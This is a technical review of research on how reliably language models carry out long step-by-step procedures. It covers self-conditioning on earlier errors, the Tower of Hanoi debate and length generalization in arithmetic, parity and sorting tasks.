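Accuracy may have fallen because the growing conversation made each turn harder, or because the models were influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share of errors among them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

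Both causes mattered. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

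Scale helped with the loss of accuracy over long histories, but not with the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because until then the history contains no mistakes. Exact match counts a run as failed from its first mistake, so self-conditioning doesn't lower that score. It does lower any score that counts correct steps after a mistake, and a researcher who looks only at average accuracy per step could mistake the drop for a procedure that breaks down at a certain length. The hazard doesn't have this problem, because at each step it includes only runs with no earlier mistakes.

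Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training made them aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also be because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh.

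Other remedies helped less. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step without this kind of training still self-conditioned. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context window, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made mistakes in the checks themselves. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

Showing the model only the most recent turns did help, because the latest total is all it needs from the past. This would be riskier for an agent that edits files or sends messages, because deleting the record of a mistake doesn't repair a damaged file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from artificial histories with no underlying environment.

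Evidence from agents also suggests that attempts are not independent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models tend to repeat an action that has just failed, so a second attempt in the same run is less useful than one in a new run.

### Many steps in a single answer

The researchers also gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With it, the numbers were much higher:

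| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures are not current limits.

The number of words may also overstate how many dependent steps the models took, because a list of numbers can be split into groups and added in any order. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which each word stood for a two-by-two matrix and the model had to multiply the matrices in order. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and thinking helped substantially, as it had before.

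### Finding the right rule

The supplied procedure can also be a finite-state machine, a table of rules such as "from cat, on red, go to desk". Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, put all the rules in the prompt, named one action per turn and had the model reply with the new state. The states and actions were named with unrelated words, so the model couldn't guess the next state from their meanings.

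On a machine with four states and five actions, larger Qwen models did better, but even Qwen3-235B stayed on the correct path in only about half of its runs. Smaller models became less accurate per turn as the conversation went on, which Samiei and colleagues attribute to self-conditioning. But they did not manipulate the history, so the growing length of the conversation could have caused the decline instead.

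The most informative test compared two machines with 80 rules each. One had 2 states and 40 actions, the other 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 50% of the time on the first machine and 100% of the time on the second. If the 50% is the share of runs without any errors, as the paper's definition says, a constant accuracy of 98.6% per step would produce it. A difference of little more than one percentage point in accuracy per step can therefore make a model look unreliable instead of perfect at 50 steps.

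Both runs had the same number of steps, so the number of chances to make an error can't explain the gap. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble picking out one rule among the 40 that begin with the same state. But on the other machine, 40 rules share the same action, so this explanation works only if the model searches by state first. Listing the rules by action instead would be a simple way to test this.

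Accuracy fell sharply when the user named two actions per turn. It recovered considerably when the model could reason in writing, which let it record the state between the two actions.

Serval examined which part of a step becomes unreliable. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers, copy a token and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Serval scored these parts separately over 20 runs.

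The running count had no errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in processing the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step, although the data don't rule out a modest rise. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterward. At first sight, this increase looks like a procedure breaking down halfway through.

The extra errors late in the run probably came from operand lookup, and the step number itself may have had no effect. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early on. The extra errors involved codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and new codes that the model reported as repeats. The model misreported 1 of 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 afterward. Later steps were harder because the model had to search farther back and among more codes.

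Serval also added 10 to the model's latest count partway through a run. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, the model returned to the true count within two steps. The count evidently depended on what the model had last written, so one error would have made every later value wrong. Putting irrelevant text before each record caused such an error in all 20 runs, although the model had made no errors without that text.

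### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues gave 15 open models procedures such as "S3 = S1 + S2, S4 = S3 − S2", along with values for S1 and S2. The benchmark has 55,000 problems, with lengths from 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95, a much smaller drop than errors accumulating at a constant rate would cause. If 63% of five-step runs are flawless, a constant accuracy would be about 91% per step, and only about 0.02% of 95-step runs would succeed.

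The real curve is much flatter, probably because it averages very different models and tasks. Mistral 7B scored 1.5% overall and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 60%. Weak models fail at every length, which lowers the average at five steps, while strong models raise it at 95 steps. We therefore can't infer any one model's error rate from an average over many models.

The difficulty of a step also changed with length. Repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and repeated division could involve numbers close to zero, which magnify small rounding errors. The scoring compared answers after rounding them to three decimal places. A model could follow the procedure correctly and still fail because the numbers had become too hard to calculate with. Accuracy was almost 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, so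 curves for addition and subtraction alone would be a better test of execution.

The look-back experiment avoids part of this problem because it moves operands farther back without adding steps. Accuracy still fell by nearly 24 percentage points, even though moving the operands back means that some intermediate results never affect the answer. Extra chances to make a mistake can't explain this drop, so individual steps must have become less reliable. This fits Kraus and colleagues' finding that putting signposts in the prompt helps.

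Many failures were missing answers or incomplete traces rather than wrong calculations. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, so missing answers could account for at most a little over half of the total 43-point decline. Incomplete traces also became more common, and in one 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 points.

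The prompt may have contributed to this. Its instructions were to show every intermediate step but also to output only the final answer. Gpt-oss-120b often answered immediately, following only the second instruction. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, so their results do not show how well the strongest models of 2026 follow such procedures.

### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

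The best-known test of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave puzzles to thinking models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and found that accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. They then added an algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm moves all disks except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and moves the others on top of it, applying the same rule to each smaller stack.

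The models did no better when given the algorithm and failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following an algorithm should take much less work than discovering one. They concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps consistently.

The sudden collapse on Tower of Hanoi is weaker evidence of a broken procedure than it seems, because each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If the error rate per move is constant, doubling the moves squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size would solve about 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% at the next five. Plotted against the number of disks, accuracy appears to collapse even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

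DeepSeek-R1's results without the supplied algorithm fit this pattern. It solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, which take at least 255 moves, and none with nine. At a constant error rate per move, it would solve about 3% of puzzles with nine disks, or less than one in 25 attempts.

Shojaee and colleagues have two arguments against this explanation. One is that DeepSeek-R1 still failed when they ran it at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable token. It failed at eight disks instead of nine, which shows that random token choice was not the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so the model may still have made small errors.

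The other argument for a broken procedure is based on where the first error occurred. Models sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but made more than 100 correct moves with ten. A constant error rate should give the same average number of correct moves before the first error for both sizes, but individual runs vary greatly. At an error rate of 1% per move, 39% of runs fail within 50 moves and 37% have no errors after 100. Occasional early failures on larger puzzles are therefore expected, and only a consistent difference over many runs would suggest a broken procedure.

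The algorithm supplied for the second puzzle, Checker Jumping, is a search that tries possible moves one after another and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it may have to explore many dead ends. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, so it is a much better test of whether a model can execute known steps.

### Output limits and other replies

Lawsen (2025) argues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models stopped because their answers were getting too long. In some outputs, the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early.

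Early stopping can't explain all the failures, because the simulator often found an illegal move long before the end. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first error typically came around move 100. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that no answers were cut off in Tower of Hanoi tests with a 30,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from their results.

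Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they almost always succeeded in a small number of trials. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves, since the computer running the program does that.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of output length more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Long answers were therefore not the only obstacle, but small errors could still add up across requests. At 99% accuracy per move, the model would solve only 8% of eight-disk puzzles, which is an average of fewer than one success in the ten attempts made at each size.

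Both replies also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles in the original study had no solution. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs of travellers, which took up to 200 moves, but it had trouble with four or five pairs and a smaller boat. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

### A fault at the same place

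A later experiment found both scattered errors and a recurring fault. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit code. The calculation takes 196 calls to software tools, including three in each of its 64 rounds. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry four large numbers from one round to the next, so a single wrong digit would make the result wrong.

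With one provider's version of the model, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of the codes (62%) were correct. A model that gets 99% of calls right would reach 14%. A constant accuracy of 99.75% per call would produce the 62%, but that figure leaves out 71 other sessions that never produced a code. Some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls. Accumulating slips can't easily explain this, since they should be spread over the whole run.

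In the MD5 task, success collapsed when the software around the model removed its earlier reasoning from the context, even though the model, prompt and input were the same. In the running-total task, removing reasoning from earlier turns may instead have protected the models against their own mistakes. The latest total remained visible in that task, whereas the MD5 task required the model to keep track of its place in a long procedure.

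Seven of the long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful runs did. A couple also skipped rounds 24 to 31. Both gaps cover the second half of a 16-round block that uses a single formula. Independent slips would hardly ever remove the same eight rounds in several runs, so this looks like a fault in how the model tracks which round it is on. By contrast, the most common fresh error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, a step the model has to get right 64 times. The same model can therefore fail at the same task both by losing track of the round and by making a slip in a repeated step.

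Gpt-oss-120b is far behind the strongest models of late 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested some of these, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on writing code for 3D worlds in which one stage has to lead to the next. Scores fell as the number of stages grew, and GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as on short sequences. The decline was much smaller when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models had to design the sequence as well as make it work, and they wrote programs instead of carrying out the steps themselves, so lower scores on longer sequences could come from poor planning, accumulated coding errors or a failure to execute known steps.

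## Does failure at greater length show that the steps were not executed?

Researchers often treat failure on longer inputs as proof that a model never learned the procedure it was writing out. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, takes the strictest view. Addition has no exceptions, so in Wei's opinion any accuracy below 100% shows that a model has learned a statistical pattern instead of the rule. In full, the argument usually runs like this:

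1. A model that executes the steps it writes applies one rule at every length.
2. Such a model succeeds on longer inputs, apart from random slips.
3. The model in question fails sharply beyond its training length.
4. Therefore it was not executing the steps.
5. Therefore it was matching patterns by position.

Models trained to compute parity on up to 20 bits tend to fail soon after the 20th bit, even though parity doesn't get harder there. Random slips would not cluster where training happened to end, so something in the model must have adapted to the training lengths. This pattern would make sense if the model never executed the steps, but it could also arise if only part of the procedure had adapted to those lengths.

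### One rule up to a limit

Only the strictest sense of execution requires one rule at every length. In that sense, a sharp failure shows that the model wasn't executing, but this adds little to the fact that the model failed. It doesn't show that the written steps contributed nothing and the model got its answers some other way, though people usually draw that stronger conclusion. Each step can depend on the one before it over a limited range of lengths. Similarly, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't add nine-digit numbers, but it adds shorter ones by a real procedure.

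A model with such a limit might have learned twenty separate rules, one for each of the first twenty bits. Or it might have learned one rule for updating the parity and a way of finding bits that works only up to the twentieth. Either model fails at bit 21, but only the one with separate rules matches patterns by position in the sense the argument depends on. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly the same components handled every step in their models, which favours a shared rule, at least within the lengths they examined.

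The length at which a model fails also depends on how the input marks the positions of digits. With Abacus embeddings, McLeish and colleagues' models trained on 20-digit sums could add 120-digit numbers. That is a sixfold extension, though Wei writes that better encodings and scratchpads have extended the range only two or three times. If changing the embeddings can move the point of failure this far, failure with ordinary position embeddings is weak evidence about whether a transformer can learn to add.

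### Matching fragments of earlier computations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that transformers rely on pattern matching. It represents each problem as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, with links from the values used to compute them. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carry of 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and the sum 34.

"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to maximize their sum without choosing any two neighbours. With or without a scratchpad, the model was nearly perfect on problems whose computation graphs resembled those in training, but failed on problems with wider or deeper graphs. Training on multiplication continued long after accuracy had stopped improving, at a cost of about $90,000, and the model still did not generalize.

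Dziri and colleagues conclude that the model solves a problem by matching parts of it to computations from training. For every intermediate result, they counted how often the whole computation leading to it had occurred in the training data. The counts were much higher for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper defines the fragments as parts of the graph that the model itself produced. A fragment containing a mistake can't match correct training data, so wrong answers would get lower counts even if the model were executing the steps. Fragments that occur often in training may also be easier to compute.

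They also calculated which output digits a model could guess without doing the full multiplication. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about an output Y that disappears once some inputs X are known:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the gain is 1. The product's first digit is also fairly predictable from their first digits. The models learned these patterns, which helps explain why many wrong answers were partly right.

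The strongest evidence against execution comes from problems that multiply a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size the paper describes as unseen in training. At least one error in the written computation preceded 82.3% of the correct final answers. In those cases, the answer evidently did not depend on the steps in the way the text suggests. The researchers suspect that, before fine-tuning, the model had been trained on many multiplication problems that included the answers but not the steps.

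Dziri and colleagues' classification of errors partly supports the view that the model did execute the steps. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct values, a propagation error is a correct calculation from wrong values, and a restoration error is a correct value from a wrong calculation. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, which Dziri and colleagues interpret as a failure to combine steps. But we would expect the same pattern from a model that builds on what it has written, because one mistake makes all the later values wrong even if every later calculation is right. Restoration errors, however, suggest that the model ignored its own steps, and they were common in the logic puzzles and the list problem.

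The researchers could not see which tokens the model attended to, and they acknowledge that their scratchpad analysis shows only correlations. They also prove that small errors alone can ruin long computations. If a step goes wrong with probability ε and a wrong state recovers with probability at most c, long-run accuracy can't exceed c / (c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. The proof applies to any imperfect model, including one that executes the steps, so a model can fail on long problems without relying on pattern matching.

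### Leaving out a block of sums

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, removed training examples to see which answers depended on them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but left out the block of 441 sums (less than 5% of the total) in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The model did well near the edges of the block but failed in the middle, where no training example was close. When they left out a random 30% of all the sums instead, the model answered every missing sum correctly.

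A block half as wide caused no failures. This is good evidence that a model answering directly relies on similar sums from training. Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning.

With a scratchpad that adds digit by digit, the failures shrank to two triangular regions. The model got 42 + 43 right but 47 + 48 wrong. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and no training example contained it. The researchers conclude that even with a scratchpad, the model repeats steps it has seen and doesn't follow rules.

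But adding in columns relies on memorised steps too. There are 200, one for each of the 100 pairs of digits with and without a carry. A model that hasn't learned one of these steps will fail whenever it needs that step, even if it executes the rest of the procedure perfectly. Hu and colleagues themselves count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic steps that a training set can easily cover. Their missing block removed some of those steps from the training data. A person would work out that 4 + 4 + 1 is 9 without having seen it, but this takes some understanding of numbers beyond the column procedure.

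The correct answers are at least as informative. The missing block contains every sum with a 4 in both tens places, so the model had never seen 4 + 4 in the tens column during fine-tuning. It probably learned from the units column that 4 + 4 is 8 and applied this in the tens column, which a model that matches steps strictly by position could not do. But the transfer was incomplete, since Hu and colleagues trace the failure on 57 + 58 to the absence of 5 + 5 from the tens column.

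### Writing the rules into the prompt

The researchers then gave the model explicit rules by putting a short Python program for addition in the prompt. At each step, the training examples quoted the relevant part of the program before applying it. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on sums of one to five digits, reached 91.1% accuracy on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% for an ordinary scratchpad. GPT-3.5 exceeded 95% on 12-digit sums after training on only 100 examples.

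Such a large improvement from explicit rules may mean that the ordinary scratchpad had not taught the model a rule. The new format may also help by naming the two digits and the carry just before the model adds them, which reduces the need to search the earlier text, an advantage Hu and colleagues mention. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the gain.

The remaining mistakes came from basic operations. The models always chose the right rule for a step but sometimes carried it out incorrectly. For instance, when the program required removing the last digit from 9 0 7 6 9 3 7, a model might remove two. These mistakes became more common with longer numbers. By Wei's standard, these models have learned no rule, even though they always chose the right one. A person who drops a digit while copying a long sum would also fail that standard.

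### Two ways to sort, one of which breaks

A model can also fail sharply beyond its training length for reasons that have little to do with position. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers without positional encoding to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Each output token works like a step, in which the model finds the next larger number in the input.

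The models saw the same data in the same order, differed only in their random initial weights, and all reached 100% accuracy at the training length. The researchers then removed the second attention layer. Some models still sorted perfectly, others failed completely, and almost none fell in between. Only the models that needed both layers could sort much longer lists nearly perfectly.

The difference came from numbers that are close together. If a list has 16 numbers between 1 and 256, the next integer after a given number is also on the list about 6% of the time, compared with about half the time for a list of 128. The one-layer solution spread its attention over about 3.6 candidates for the next number at the training length and 8.7 at eight times that length. For the first layer of the two-layer solution, the figures were 1.5 and 3.1.

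The one-layer models also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers. These lists contain no new positions, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure. Such a model seems to apply the same rule to every list, but the rule works badly on numbers that are close in value, and long lists contain more of them. This contradicts the premise that a model with one rule for all lengths will make only random slips on longer inputs. It also shows that 100% accuracy on random test problems doesn't prove that a model has learned the exact rule.

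In the two-layer solution, the first layer mostly handles numbers whose successor is close. When the successor is farther away, the first layer seems to supply an upper limit, and the second layer searches between the current number and that limit. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing attention onto a chosen token and checking whether the model then wrote it. For large gaps, the model almost always wrote the chosen token when they did this in the second layer, while the first layer's direct influence on the output weakened.

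Small changes to the scale of the initial weights determined which solution a model learned. When both layers started at the same scale, 26% of models learned the two-layer solution. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero.

The pattern reversed when the task was finding the smallest number in a list, where models that used one layer generalized better than those that used both. Models that used both layers had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. Models that used one layer had more trouble with repeated numbers. Neither solution is better in general, because length generalization depends on which weakness longer inputs expose.

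### Other shortcuts and failures without position

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) describes a shortcut that depends on content. The model is given a network in which several arms lead out from a centre, and it has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. During training, it always has the correct earlier points when it predicts the next one, so it can find every point after the choice of arm by looking up the link from the previous point. It learns this lookup but not how to choose the arm, so it chooses no better than chance.

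When Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the earlier points during training, models could learn the task on small networks. The test networks were the same size as those in training, so this isn't a failure of length generalization. It shows that a model can base nearly every step on the previous one, as the procedure requires, and still usually get the wrong answer.

Repeated updates can also degrade a model's internal state. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied looped transformers on long chains of linked facts. On extremely long chains, the intermediate results became less reliable with each repetition, and the models rarely recovered after an error.

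### An addition failure in four stages

A failure can have several causes, and some may stay hidden until others are removed. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. These sums contain all 200 steps of column addition, yet the models failed on three-digit sums. Shintani then added training examples that targeted one fault at a time, and each addition revealed the next fault.

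| Fault | Training examples added | Effect on exact match |
|---|---|---|
| The model can add 49 + 07 but not 049 + 007 | The same small sums in three-digit layout | From 0.08% to 44.3% on such sums |
| It treats the hundreds digit as a mark for a carry | Examples aimed at the hundreds digit | Still below 5% on true three-digit sums, but the preference for the wrong digit reversed |
| It gets the leading digits right but joins the wrong digits to them | Last digits together with the correct leading digits | From 31–42% to 54–70% |
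| The tens digit is too low without a carry into the hundreds and too high with one | Examples that correct both tendencies | From 66.4% to 82.2% on the hardest sums |

The layout fault is good evidence for matching by position, because adding a few zeros made the model fail on sums it otherwise solved. A simplified form of position coupling did not fix the fault. Cho and colleagues got much better results with position coupling, but their training data covered many lengths, while Shintani's initial data covered only one length.

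The carry fault is different. In the sum of two numbers below 100, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. A model that learns to write the carry there is therefore right on every training example, and none of those examples shows that the hundreds digit can depend on anything else.

Shintani's models wrote no intermediate steps, so the results don't directly show how a scratchpad fails. They do show that a model can learn every local step and still fail at greater length, and that "matching by position" describes only part of the failure.

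### A correct step from the wrong starting point

In some written traces, the model still performs an update correctly on operands it has got wrong. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model sorts a list by swapping neighbours. Given the list 1 3 4 2 5, it correctly chooses to swap the 3 and the 4, but it writes 1 4 2 3 5 instead of 1 4 3 2 5. In the next step, it correctly swaps the third and fourth numbers of this wrong list. The paper reports more cases of the model looping or inventing states at greater depths.

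*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) presents related errors as evidence for pattern matching. The researchers trained a model to apply a letter substitution twice, then asked it to apply the substitution once. The model added tokens to its reasoning, apparently to reach the length it had learned. In another case, an unfamiliar prompt format led the model to fill out its answer with nearly random letters, though it replaced A with N and T with G, as the rule required. The output's length had become tied to the training examples, but the model still applied the substitution when the format changed.

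### When the lookup goes wrong

Models can fail to look up the right bit at different points in the scratchpad. Anil and colleagues' models may have gone wrong in the early steps because they looked for bits by distance. The model that Ebrahimi and colleagues examined seems to have counted from the start of the string instead and lost its place only after the 20th bit. The table shows which of these quantities, for a 40-bit string, are new to a model trained on up to 20 bits.

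| Step | Distance back to the bit | Place from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (new) | 1 (familiar) |
| 20 | 40 (new) | 20 (familiar) |
| 21 | 40 (new) | 21 (new) |

A model that looks tokens up by distance has difficulty from the first step, while one that counts from the start can complete 20 steps. Positional encodings may have influenced which method each model learned. The T5 biases in LaMDA can favour a particular range of distances, but ALiBi, which BLOOMZ uses, only favours nearby tokens. Lookup by distance may therefore have been harder for BLOOMZ to learn.

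The comparison is imperfect, because in this test Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated each token's influence, not accuracy. The right bit can influence a step that still comes out wrong, so we can't be sure the first 20 steps were all correct. Distance was also just part of the problem for LaMDA.

Dummy tokens could test this explanation. If the model finds bits by distance, inserting five dummy tokens between the input and the scratchpad should make it look about five places away from the right bit. If it counts from the start, inserting five before the input should have the same effect.

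Two models could both be close to guessing on 40-bit strings even if one executes half of the procedure correctly and the other goes wrong at the first step. Looking only at their final answers would not reveal this difference.

### A small transformer that executes exactly

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a transformer that provably applies one rule at every depth. It evaluates logical expressions in full brackets, such as ((true or false) and (not false)), by repeating these steps:

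1. Count the opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested parts.
2. In each of these parts, use attention to bring the operator and its operands together.
3. Look up the result in a small network that stores the truth table.
4. Replace the part with its result and leave everything else unchanged.
5. Stop when no brackets remain.

The example becomes (true and true), then true. Each pass removes one level of brackets without changing the value of the expression, so the method works for any number of levels. Ito and colleagues first set the network's 280 parameters by hand. They then trained the same design from random weights on expressions with one or two levels.

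The trained models were right on every test expression with 3 to 30 levels. Versions for modular arithmetic and list operations did equally well, and 28 of the 30 training runs across the three tasks succeeded. The learned weights for counting brackets exactly matched those set by hand. The attention weights often differed but worked just as well.

Ordinary looped transformers given the same training scored between 50% and 61% on logical expressions with three levels, where guessing gives 50%. The special design learned an exact rule from the same examples, so the training data was consistent with one. The ordinary models had learned something else that fitted short expressions. This supports Wei's view of such failures, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure the ordinary models lacked.

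Lookup is a likely candidate, because the special design solves much of it before training. The design can count brackets and restrict attention to one part of an expression at a time, so training mainly fills in the details. Wei's own network also avoids distant lookup, by updating each place from its neighbours. After training on 16-digit sums, it added million-digit numbers without error.

The design by Ito and colleagues needs fully bracketed input and doesn't directly support long addition with carries. Within these limits, it sets a high standard for claims that a model executes the steps, since it comes with a proof, the weights are few enough to inspect, and the trained models pass tests far beyond the training range.

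### What a written step reports

A written step shows its result but not which tokens the model used to compute it. If the model used the old state and got the XOR right, a change from 1 to 0 in the parity scratchpad means that it also used a 1 from the input. But the running example has four ones, and the text doesn't show which of them the model used. The model may even have ignored the old state and counted all the ones so far.

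A more detailed scratchpad can name the operand, but the model writes that name too. The multiplication results of Dziri and colleagues show that a correct answer can follow a computation that doesn't lead to it. Changing a written state can reveal that a model is recounting instead of using that state, but finding out which bit a step depends on requires changing the input bits as well.

Suppose a model has read 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, has written 1 1, and is about to write the third state. The table shows what three hypothetical models would write after each change.

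| Change | Uses the old state and the third bit | Recounts the first three bits | Uses the old state but reads the fourth bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First bit becomes 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third bit becomes 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth bit becomes 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second written state becomes 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the model that follows the stated procedure responds to the third bit and the old state, and to no other bits. The recounting model responds to a bit it should already have finished with. The model that reads the fourth bit updates the state correctly but looks up the wrong bit, as its response to the fourth bit shows.

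Repeating these changes at every step, on strings within and beyond the training range, would show where a failing model reads from. If the output at step 25 of a 40-bit string consistently depends on bit 17 and the old state, the model is still executing an update, but on the wrong operand. If the output depends on many bits, the model may be recounting or spreading its attention too widely.

A further test could adapt the method that Gatmiry and colleagues used on sorting. At step 25, the experimenter would force the attention head that fetches the operand to attend to bit 25 and leave the rest of the network alone. This would test the update in the original model, whereas the masking experiment by Anil and colleagues tested it in a separately trained one. If the model then writes the correct parity for every combination of bit and old state, the update still works beyond the training length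 and the lookup was at fault. If it doesn't, the update may depend on position too, although forcing the attention pattern can also disturb the network in ways unrelated to the update.
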